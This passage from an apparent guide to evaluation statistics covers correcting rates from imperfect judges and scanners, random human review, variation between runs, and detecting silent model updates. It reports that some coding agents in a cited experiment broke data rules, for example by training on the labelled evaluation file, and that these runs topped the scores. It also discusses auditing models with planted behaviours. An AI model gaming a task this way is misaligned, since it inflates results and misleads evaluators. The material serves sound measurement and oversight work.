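flagged rate + specificity − 1 = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Dividing by the bracket on the right gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

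For the new evaluation, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. For the 6.5% flagged in the earlier example, the formula gives the true rate of 2%. The formula requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, meaning the scanner flags a larger share of violations than of clean transcripts.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For this scanner, the error changes direction at a true rate of 20%, where missed violations and false alarms are equal in number.

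The corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluator has scanned a limited number of transcripts and has only estimated the scanner's error rates. Suppose that the sensitivity comes from 100 positive calibration cases and the specificity from 200 negative ones. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

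In this formula, f is the flagged rate, r the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The scanner read n transcripts, and the calibration set has m₀ negative and m₁ positive cases. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is about 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 14.0%. An evaluator who treated the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 as exact would get a misleadingly narrow interval, from 6.6% to 12.0%.

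| Source of uncertainty | Share of the variance | 95% interval with four times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 200 negative calibration cases | 62% | 5.9% to 12.7% |
| 1,000 scanned transcripts | 34% | 5.3% to 13.3% |
| 100 positive calibration cases | 4% | 4.8% to 13.9% |

The corrected rate depends more on specificity than on sensitivity because most of the transcripts are clean. If the true specificity is one point higher than the estimate, the corrected rate rises by about 1.2 points, whereas a one-point error in sensitivity changes it by about 0.1 points. An evaluator who wants a more precise rate should therefore put extra labeling effort into clean transcripts rather than violations.

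The formula is less reliable with small calibration sets. Lee and colleagues recommend a version that adds one success and one failure to each set of calibration cases and makes a similar adjustment to the scanned transcripts. In this example, the adjusted interval is 4.2% to 13.8%.

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether the true rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate the flagged rate expected if the true rate were at the limit, then subtract a margin for uncertainty. The observed flagged rate must be below the result. For a limit of 15%, the expected flagged rate is 16.25% and the margin is about three points, so the observed 12% passes because it is below 13.2%. For a limit of 10%, the flagged rate would have to be below 9.6%, so the evaluator can't claim that the true rate is below 10%, although the best estimate is 9.3%.

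Intervals can be very wide in practice. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used this correction in an audit of 17 models for authoritarian attitudes. It estimated that 52.1% of EuroLLM 9B's open answers to survey questions were authoritarian, with a 95% interval from 33.0% to 100%. The interval includes uncertainty about the judges' error rates, and leaving that uncertainty out would have made the estimate look much more precise.

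### When the scanner flags too little

The correction can produce a negative rate. If the scanner had flagged 40 of the 1,000 transcripts, the formula would give −1.3%, because a scanner with a specificity of 0.95 should raise about 50 false alarms even if there are no violations. The shortfall could be chance, or the specificity could be higher than the calibration set estimate. Lee and colleagues set such negative results to zero. The evaluator should still report the interval, which runs from 0% to about 3.1%, because "0%" alone would suggest that the model never breaks a rule.

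A scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would almost certainly flag at least one of the 1,000 transcripts. If it flagged none, either the software has failed or the measured specificity does not apply to these transcripts.

Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering system in which a judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed. The gate passed every conversation in a batch of 100, but people who read them confirmed 23 different defects. In another batch, people found nine recurring problems and the gate caught two (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%).

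If the gate flags nothing, no correction can recover the 23 defects. With a flagged rate of zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number for any useful tool, and it divides zero by zero if the gate has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. The evaluator needs another source of information, which in practice means having people read some conversations.

The judge had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described a fault in the shopping cart or in how the agent handled a customer's confirmation. The judge had no category for such faults, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under the brand's tone. The gate did not use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The fault was therefore largely in the harness, and a single known-answer control, such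 as a conversation in which the agent orders the wrong item, could have exposed it.

The study covers one agent, and its program-generated customer scenarios include many difficult cases, so the gate might catch a larger share of problems in ordinary conversations. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a gate this weak could understate the defect rate by a factor of three to six. They present this calculation only as an illustration because they assumed the gate's specificity and used the share of recurring problems as its sensitivity.

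### Carrying error rates to another agent

More seriously, error rates measured on one agent's transcripts may be wrong for another's. Suppose that the 12% flagged rate comes from a new agent whose violations are subtler, and that the scanner catches only 40% of them. The true rate is then 0.07 ÷ 0.35, or 20%. An evaluator still using a sensitivity of 0.80 would report 9.3%, with an interval from 4.7% to 14.0% that excludes the true rate. A larger calibration set from the old agent would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

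The error can also reverse a comparison. If a second agent breaks rules in 12% of its transcripts and the scanner catches 80% of its violations, its corrected rate is an accurate 12%. The evaluator would conclude that the first agent is safer because its corrected rate is 9.3%, even though it breaks rules in 20% of its transcripts.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error for large samples:

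error = [r × (Se(new) − Se(old)) + (1 − r) × (Sp(old) − Sp(new))] ÷ (Se(old) + Sp(old) − 1)

where r is now the new agent's true rate. In the example, the error is 0.20 × (0.40 − 0.80) ÷ 0.75, or −10.7 points, which is the difference between 20% and 9.3%. The judge need not know which agent it is reading for this to happen. If it makes more mistakes on long transcripts and one agent produces longer transcripts, the two agents will have different error rates.

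Lee and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen estimate as unbiased even when the calibration set differs from the transcripts under test. This is true if the two differ only in how common violations are, because sensitivity and specificity then stay the same. It isn't true if violations are harder to recognise in the transcripts under test.

The evidence that error rates vary this much in practice comes from AgentRewardBench, a dataset of expert-labelled runs by web-browsing agents. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of this dataset, which they did not repeat. In that analysis, the sensitivity of three judges, meaning the share of truly successful runs each accepted, was between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of transcripts. It fell to 0.18, 0.36 and 0.48 on the longest third, which included runs that had reached a length limit. In the same analysis, correcting one agent's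 success rate with error rates measured on the other agents gave results that were off by between −18.6 and +9.7 points. Longer runs may also involve harder tasks or differ in other ways, so these figures do not show that length itself causes the errors.

Ameur and colleagues tested the correction in simulations, not on live judges. They simulated four agents whose transcripts differed and gave the correction the exact average error rates for the calibration data. Its estimates were still wrong by up to 24.5 points, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time. These numbers depend on the simulation's design. They show how badly the method can fail, but the AgentRewardBench figures are better evidence of the errors an evaluator might encounter in practice.

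One possible remedy is to measure error rates separately for each kind of transcript. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 groups, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 calibration labels, the groups that had enough labels covered only 21% of the new agent's transcripts, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, coverage reached 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points.

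If the calibration set doesn't cover some kinds of transcript, the evaluator can report a range that allows for every possibility in those groups. In one simulated example, the range was 44.5% to 64.5% and contained the true rate of 52.5%. Extrapolating from short transcripts gave a single estimate of 43.1%, which was 9.4 percentage points too low.

Extra judges may not help either. A majority vote among repeated calls to the same judge lowers accuracy on transcripts that the judge usually gets wrong. If each call is independent and right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Different models can also make the same mistakes. The earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench found that the judges' errors were related, and two of the three judges shared an underlying model. CAISI's average of three reviewers can reduce the effect of one reviewer's occasional error, but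 not of an error that all three make.

### Sending a random sample to human review

A more dependable solution is to have people label a random sample of the new agent's own transcripts. Suppose they read 300 of the 1,000 transcripts in the example where the true rate is 20%. On average, they find 60 violations, while the scanner flags 36 of the same 300 transcripts. The scanner therefore undercounts by 24 in 300, or eight percentage points. Adding eight points to the flagged rate of 12% gives 20%, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the scanner's sensitivity or specificity.

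This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the Rogan–Gladen correction and finds that it gives more precise results when the labelled cases are a random sample. With 300 random labels, 1,000 other scanned transcripts and the original error rates of 0.80 and 0.95, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points either way, compared with 4.5 for Rogan–Gladen.

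The sample has to be random. With the earlier calibration set of 100 violations and 200 clean transcripts, the same calculation would turn a flagged rate of 12% into 15.3% instead of 9.3%. The scanner undercounts violations in that set mainly because the evaluator included so many of them.

Evaluators often have good reason to review some transcripts more than others, for instance to read every flagged one. They can do this if they decide beforehand how likely each transcript is to be reviewed, and allow for that probability afterwards. Ameur and colleagues recommend an estimator called augmented inverse-probability weighting:

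estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ) × (Yᵢ − mᵢ)]

For each transcript i, mᵢ is the predicted probability that it contains a violation, and Yᵢ is the human label, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Rᵢ is 1 if a person reviewed the transcript and 0 if not, and φᵢ is the probability that it would be chosen for review. The evaluator starts with a prediction for every transcript and, for each one a person reviews, adds the prediction's error, Yᵢ − mᵢ, divided by φᵢ. An error in a transcript that had a one-in-four chance of review counts four times, because on average three similar transcripts went unread for each one reviewed.

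Suppose people read all 120 flagged transcripts and each of the 880 unflagged ones with probability 25%. They find 80 violations among the flagged transcripts and 30 among the about 220 unflagged ones they read. The evaluator had predicted a 2% chance of a violation in each unflagged transcript.

| Step for the unflagged transcripts | Violations |
|---|---|
| Predicted in all 880 | 17.6 |
| Predicted in the 220 reviewed | 4.4 |
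| Found in the 220 reviewed | 30 |
| Error, multiplied by four | 102.4 |
| Corrected total (17.6 + 102.4) | 120 |

Adding the 80 violations among the flagged transcripts gives 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The 2% prediction was far too low, but the random review corrected it. The approximate 95% interval for these 1,000 transcripts is 16% to 24%. A better prediction would narrow the interval slightly, but a bad one does not bias the result. The prediction for a transcript must not use that transcript's own human label, so in practice the evaluator divides the transcripts into groups and predicts each group from the labels in the others.

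Every transcript needs some chance of review. If the evaluator never reads unflagged transcripts from one type of task, the estimate can't include the violations missed there. Very small chances of review are also a problem, because one violation found in a transcript that had a 1% chance of review counts as about 100.

Reading every flagged transcript is a good way to find violations, but estimating their number is more efficient when reviews are concentrated where the outcome is hardest to predict. In the example, the best plan for 340 reviews would cover about 45% of the flagged transcripts and 32% of the unflagged ones. The gain over a uniform random sample is often small. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the uniform sample gave an estimate with a variance only about 8% higher than the best possible allocation did, so an evaluator can reasonably choose the simpler method.

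In the simulation with four agents, the average estimates from random review were within 0.3 points of the true rates, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time. In the simulation with 48 groups, reviewing a random 12% of the new agent's transcripts gave an average error of about two points, compared with 7.7 points for separate error rates based on 4,800 labels. Ameur and colleagues have not yet tested the method with live judges on real agents. But the argument that it is unbiased does not depend on the simulations, because the evaluator controls how the sample is drawn.

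The method assumes that the human labels are correct. If reviewers recognised only 80% of the violations they read and made no other mistakes, the estimate would be 16% instead of 20%. Zhang and colleagues' two reviewers missed defects they were specifically looking for, so an evaluator should have a second person read at least part of the random sample.

### Checking the result as reviews come in

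Human review is expensive, so an evaluator may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if it is calculated once, at a planned sample size. If the evaluator recalculates it after every transcript, it is more likely to miss the true rate at least once. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations of up to 3,000 transcripts each, recalculating the interval after every transcript. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the evaluations.

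A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however often the evaluator looks. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets against each possible rate θ, starting with a fortune of 1. After each transcript, reviewed or not, the evaluator calculates:

W = m − θ + (R/φ) × (Y − m)

If θ is the true rate, W is zero on average, so the bets are fair. A bet that the true rate is higher than θ multiplies the gambler's fortune by 1 + λW, and a bet that it is lower multiplies it by 1 − λW, where λ is a fixed bet size. Ameur and colleagues average the fortunes from bets in both directions and at several sizes. They keep λ smaller than the lowest review probability so that no single transcript can bankrupt the gambler.

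In a fair game, the chance that a fortune starting at 1 ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator therefore excludes every rate against which the gambler's fortune is 20 or more, and the remaining rates form the current interval. These intervals contained the true rate at every look in 99.5% of the 200 simulated evaluations. At the end, however, they were wider on average than ordinary intervals, so an evaluator who plans to look only once is better off with an ordinary interval.

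The evaluator may change the predictions and review probabilities from one transcript to the next, but has to set them before seeing the current transcript's label. With several agents, each agent's sequence needs a stricter limit. For four agents and a total error rate of 5%, the gambler's fortune has to reach 80 before the evaluator excludes a rate.

The guarantee also requires that the agent stay unchanged and that its tasks be drawn independently. Ten runs on each of 100 tasks do not qualify, because runs of the same task are not independent. If the developer updates the agent partway through, the true rate may change, and the evaluator has to start a new sequence.

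## Separating tool error from variation between runs

When a repeated evaluation gives a different score, the tested model may have behaved differently, or the tool may have judged the same behaviour differently. More runs average out both kinds of variation, but they don't correct a tool that makes the same mistake every time. The evaluator can find the source of the variation by repeating one part of the evaluation and keeping the rest fixed.

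| Source of variation | What to repeat | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge or scanner | The grading | Saved transcripts |
| Environment, such as websites and timing | Recorded actions, in a fresh copy of the environment | The actions |
| Inference hardware and batching | One prompt, many times at temperature 0 | The prompt and model version |
| Sampling | The same prompt at the normal temperature | The prompt and model version |
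| All of the above together | Complete runs | The tasks and settings |
| Choice of tasks | The calculation of the score, on randomly drawn tasks | The recorded results |

The last experiment needs no new runs. From a benchmark of 100 tasks, the evaluator draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score from the recorded results. The evaluator does this thousands of times, and the spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on which tasks the benchmark contains.

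Chen tested the environment by replaying 33,402 recorded tool calls. Every output matched the original, so the τ-bench database had added no variation. Developers can also build an environment that hardly varies. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use items such as access tokens before they expire and without altering them. A simulated clock controls the time, a fixed seed determines the details of each task, and a program checks the result. The reference solutions passed all 330 trials. Any difference between two runs of the same task should therefore come mainly from the model and the service that hosts it. However, each run is limited to 600 seconds of real time, so a slow server could still turn a pass into a failure.

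### Regrading fixed transcripts

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured a judge's variation separately from the total variation between runs. Their benchmark, *MM-ToolSandBox*, tests agents that act on photographs and screenshots while talking to a simulated user, and a language-model judge decides whether each run succeeded. To measure the judge's variation, they had it grade the same transcripts three times. To measure the total, they repeated the complete evaluation three times, with a fresh agent, user and environment each time.

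| Tested model | Standard deviation of the score, grading repeated | Standard deviation of the score, everything repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 points | 1.21 points |
| KIMI 2.6 | 0.79 points | 0.70 points |

The complete repeats include the judge's variation, because the judge graded the new runs too. If the judge's variation is independent of the rest, the variances add up, and the evaluator can subtract one from the other:

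variance from agent, user and environment = total variance − judge variance

For GPT-5.4 this is 1.21² − 0.95² = 0.56, a standard deviation of 0.75 points, so the judge would account for about 60% of the total variance. For KIMI 2.6 the result is negative, which is impossible for a variance. Three repeats are too few for this calculation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate. The measurements suggest that both sources of variation are small on this benchmark, but they don't show which is larger.

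A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Three human experts labelled 100 of the transcripts and passed 44 by majority vote, while the judge passed 34. It failed 12 of the 44 successful runs and passed two of the 56 unsuccessful ones. This ten-point bias is about ten times the standard deviation from regrading, but regrading with the same judge would never reveal it. The violation scanner in the running example could also flag the same 49 clean transcripts every time.

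In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested ten reasoning strategies and 12 models on six tasks, running each combination 30 times. They then clarified the prompts and improved the parsers, which extract the answer from a model's reply and can reject an answer over a harmless difference in format. Average scores rose, but the confidence intervals stayed almost as wide. Repeating the runs 30 times could not reveal that the original scores were too low, because every run used the same prompts and parsers.

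### Why variation remains at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a language model should always choose the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word), so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server batches together. The effect on a token's score is tiny, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. That token becomes part of the model's context, so later choices can change too.

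Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same model at temperature 0 on a problem in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and solved the problem. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, setting the temperature to 0 delayed the typical first difference between two runs only from token 5 to token 56.

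Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier work that explains the variation by rounding and batching, but they did not test these explanations separately. Potamitis and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 and found about as much variation at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. They leave the cause to future work. With agents, the environment can also add variation, because a different time or file order in a tool's output changes the model's next prompt.

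Temperature 0 can also change the ability being measured. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 points at both temperatures. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 for repeatability would have underestimated the model by 11 points and gained no precision. It is better to test at the temperature users will have and measure the variation between runs.

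### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs from three models, each tested with two scaffolds and at two temperatures. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified ten times. A combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, but this gap tends to grow with the number of repeats, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

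At the median, an evaluator needs nine runs of the benchmark with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

Scores on a single task can vary much more from run to run, relative to the differences between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored each finished program on a million flights that the agent had not seen. The score was the probability that the program ranks a random late flight above a random punctual one. In the main experiment, in September 2026, they combined three agents with two models and ran each of the six combinations 52 times under the same settings.

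The six average scores differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of one combination. The researchers calculated that with only three runs of each agent on the same model, the weaker agent would have the higher average in 28% to 44% of comparisons. They estimate that reliably telling two agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. These figures are based on the largest gaps in the data, which may exaggerate the true gaps, so a new comparison could need more runs.

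They also measured how much of the variation came from the scorer. Running a finished program again changed its score by no more than about 0.0002 in the cases they checked. The limited number of test flights added a standard error of about 0.0005, around a twentieth of the variation between runs. Almost all of the variation therefore came from the agents and the hosted models. The researchers could not hold the hosting service constant, so unannounced updates could have caused some of that variation.

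### pass@k, pass^k and intraclass correlation

Evaluators have several ways to summarise repeated runs. Suppose that a model attempts a task m times and succeeds c times. For any k up to m, two measures use these counts:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator averages each measure over all tasks. pass@k estimates how often at least one of k attempts succeeds, which matters when the user can recognise and keep a good result. When every customer needs the right answer, the relevant measure is pass^k, which estimates how often all k attempts succeed. For a task solved in five of ten runs, pass@2 is 78% and pass^2 is 22%. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

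The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks:

intraclass correlation = B ÷ (B + W)

B is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. If the correlation is 1, every run of a task has the same outcome, so a second run adds no information. If it is 0, all tasks have the same success rate, and repeating a task is as informative as trying a new one.

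The table compares two hypothetical agents with two real ones from the study of 60,000 runs. The real agents' intraclass correlations are rough estimates based on the standard deviations between their runs.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
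| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | about 0.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | about 0.7 |

Scoring errors distort pass@k and pass^k more than they distort an ordinary success rate. Suppose a scorer wrongly passes 5% of failed runs, independently each time. An agent that can't solve a task would have a measured pass@10 of about 40%. If the scorer instead wrongly fails 5% of successful runs, a perfect agent would have a measured pass^10 of about 60%.

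Rule-breaking can also inflate the score when someone keeps the best of several attempts. In the flight experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file. These ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, and excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Keeping the best of three attempts after rejecting such runs still gave a better program than a single attempt, although three attempts were too few to rank the agents.

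In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting the intraclass correlation alongside accuracy. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. On the hardest level, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an intraclass correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 had 44.2% and 0.63. They interpret the higher correlation as evidence that GPT-5's improvement is genuine.

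This goes too far, because the intraclass correlation depends on the tasks as well as the agent. An agent that solves each task in 95% of runs has a correlation of 0, although it is more dependable than either GPT model here. A confidence interval for the difference in accuracy gives evidence of whether an improvement is genuine. The intraclass correlation is more useful for deciding how many runs and tasks the evaluation needs.

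### What more runs cannot reduce

Suppose that a benchmark has n tasks and the model attempts each one k times. If its true success rate on a task is p, the outcome of a single run has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of k independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. The average of p(1 − p) over tasks is W, so variation between runs contributes W/k to the result for a randomly chosen task. The difference in difficulty between tasks contributes B. The variance of one task's result is therefore B + W/k, and averaging n independently chosen tasks divides it by n:

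variance of the score = B/n + W/(nk)

More runs reduce only the second part. Even with unlimited runs, B/n remains, because the benchmark contains only some of the tasks that it could have contained. Compared with one run per task, repetition can reduce the variance by at most this factor:

(B + W) ÷ B = 1 ÷ intraclass correlation

W also includes variation in the judge's verdicts, unless the evaluator removes it by regrading. Neither part includes the judge's bias.

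Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this ceiling for 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. For the 14 models with consistent settings, the median intraclass correlation was 0.74, so the formula predicts a ceiling of about 1.34. They report the same median, with individual models ranging from 1.05 to 1.71. Because they calculate the ceiling from the same components, this match checks only the algebra, not the formula's assumptions. A better test uses the fact that an interval becomes too narrow when all five runs of a problem are treated as independent. The formula predicts that it will be too narrow by a factor of 1.99, and resampling the problems and runs gave 2.05.

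A ceiling of 1.34 means that unlimited runs would narrow a confidence interval by only 14%. Repetition helped little because about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. The models also ran at a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and wrote each program in a single step. The ceiling can be much higher for agents: GPT-4o's correlation of 0.30 on the hardest GAIA questions implies a ceiling of about 3.3.

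If an evaluator can afford a fixed number of runs, the formula favours more tasks over more repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which B is five times W. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. When new tasks are expensive, Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs per task as:

k = √(W × cost of a task ÷ (B × cost of a run))

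Given their median results, five runs per task would be best only if a new task cost about 70 to 90 times as much as a run. But an evaluator needs at least two runs of each task to estimate W, and they recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task.

### When 896 runs are worth 105

Investigator agents are subject to the same limits. AuditBench has 56 models with planted behaviours, and the agent audits each one 16 times, which makes 896 runs per setting. Here the models take the place of tasks. The number of independent runs that would carry the same information is:

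equivalent runs = nk ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × intraclass correlation)

If the correlation is 0.5, about the value calculated above for DeepSWE-preview, the 896 runs are equivalent to about 105 independent runs (896 ÷ 8.5).

| Audits of each model | Total audits | Equivalent independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 |
| 4 | 224 | 90 |
| 16 | 896 | 105 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 112 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. The 896 audits would be equivalent to about 163 independent audits assuming a correlation of 0.3, and about 69 assuming 0.8. An evaluator could calculate the actual correlation from the figures for each model.

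The agent's success rate with chat alone was 35.5%. Treating all 896 audits as independent gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. For a claim about new models made in the same way, the audits are equivalent to only 105 independent ones, and the margin is 9.1 points. For a claim about these 56 models only, differences between models no longer add uncertainty, and the margin is 2.2 points. The usual calculation therefore gives a margin that is too narrow for the first claim and too wide for the second. Zhou and colleagues found the same on their benchmark, where the usual intervals were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide for the existing ones.

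Even 105 may be too many, because the 56 models share 14 behaviours. HiBayES, from the AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* series, is a statistical framework for nested results, such as audits within models and models within behaviours. Comparing two auditing techniques is easier if both examined the same models. The evaluator can then subtract one technique's success rate from the other's for each model and base the interval on the 56 differences, so models that are hard for both techniques don't add to the uncertainty.

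### Deciding whether a rare behaviour is present

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know whether a model ever does something, not how often. If a model breaks a rule in 5% of its runs, the chance that n independent runs include at least one violation is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That chance reaches 95% at 59 runs.

In the running example, 5% of runs contain a violation and the scanner catches 80% of violations, so each run has a 4% chance of producing a correct flag. The chance of at least one correct flag in n runs is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 74 runs. For a behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs, the evaluator would need 149 runs for a 95% chance that it appears at least once, and 186 for a 95% chance that the scanner flags it.

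The scanner also wrongly flags 5% of clean transcripts. Over 74 runs of a harmless model, it raises 3.7 false flags on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷⁴, or about 98%. If the evaluator treated any flag as proof, almost every harmless model would fail. To keep the chance of any false flag over 74 runs to 5%, the scanner would need a specificity of about 99.93%.

The table compares this rule with some alternatives, where the misbehaving model breaks a rule in 5% of its runs.

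| Raise the alarm if | Runs | Harmless model accused | Misbehaving model accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner flags any run | 74 | 98% | Over 99% |
| The scanner flags at least 8 runs | 74 | 3% | 32% |
| The scanner flags at least 34 runs | 500 | 5% | 95% |
| Two scanners with independent errors flag the same run | 93 | 21% | 96% |
| A person confirms at least one flagged run | 74 | 0% if the person makes no mistakes | 95% |

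Counting flags protects harmless models from false accusations, but with 74 runs it misses two thirds of the misbehaving ones. The misbehaving model averages 6.5 flags and the harmless one 3.7, so their counts often overlap. With 500 runs the counts overlap less, but the rule then depends on an accurate estimate of the tool's specificity. If the true specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, a harmless model would average 35 flags and the evaluator would accuse it more than half the time.

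A second scanner removes most false flags if its errors are independent of the first one's. But language models often misread the same transcripts, so the actual false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 21%.

Human confirmation works best here. The reviewer reads only about four of the 74 transcripts for a harmless model, and six or seven for the misbehaving model. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of the violations, the evaluator needs 93 runs instead of 74. One confirmed violation shows that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is.

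In the flight experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used a rule of this kind. Two programs searched every finished piece of code for forbidden uses of the data. The researchers read every flagged case and cleared seven, four of which were plain tracing errors. Two of the six combinations of agent and model had no violations in 52 runs, and the worst had five. A combination that broke the rules at the overall rate of 3.2% would still have an 18% chance of showing no violations in 52 runs, so the two clean combinations may not be safer than the others.

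All these run counts assume the runs are independent. If a model breaks the rule every time on 5% of tasks and never on the others, repeating a task adds no information. Sixty runs on 60 different tasks would have a 95% chance of including a violation, but ten runs on each of six tasks would have only a 26% chance. An evaluator searching for a rare behaviour should therefore spread the runs over as many tasks as possible.

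## Detecting updates and deciding what to validate again

An evaluator who repeats an evaluation to measure variation between runs assumes that the model, the tools and the calculations stay the same. If any of them changes, the error rates measured earlier may no longer apply. Suppose that the violation scanner flagged 6.5% of a model's transcripts in March and 12% in June. Four kinds of change could explain the rise:

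- The developer changed the model's weights, for instance by training it further.
- The provider changed something around the weights, such as the serving software, the hardware, a safety filter or the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message).
- The judge or scanner changed. Many of these tools run on hosted language models, which have updates of their own.
- The evaluator changed the harness, the tasks or the statistics.

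Users can easily mistake a change in the software around a model for a change in the model itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes in March and April 2026 made Anthropic's programming agent worse, while the weights and the API stayed the same. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of one of these changes. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. An evaluator who tested the same model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

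### What a pinned version guarantees

A model name can be an alias, which points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, or a pinned name, which often includes a date and is meant to keep pointing to the same version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied nine providers and found that the alias "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. An evaluator should therefore use a pinned name and save it with every transcript.

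Pinning protects the evaluator from planned upgrades, but the provider can still change the system prompt, the safety filter or the routing of requests. It can also quantize the model, storing the weights less precisely to save computing power. Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not disclose it. All nine providers offered versioned names, and five documented names that users could pin. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety report. Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the random seed doesn't prevent silent changes, because these settings only reduce variation within a version.

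The same model name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default. OpenAI's own API does not have this filter, so a refusal rate measured on one service may not hold on the other.

The hosting company Replicate offers a stronger guarantee. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from the files that changes if any file changes. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who records the hash can later check that the deployment is identical. None of the nine providers offers an equivalent, so evaluators usually have to look for changes in the outputs.

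### Comparing two sets of outputs

Even an unchanged model's outputs vary, so the evaluator collects two sets of outputs at different times and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same probabilities for every possible answer. The significance level sets the false-alarm rate, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. The test's power is the share of real changes that it detects.

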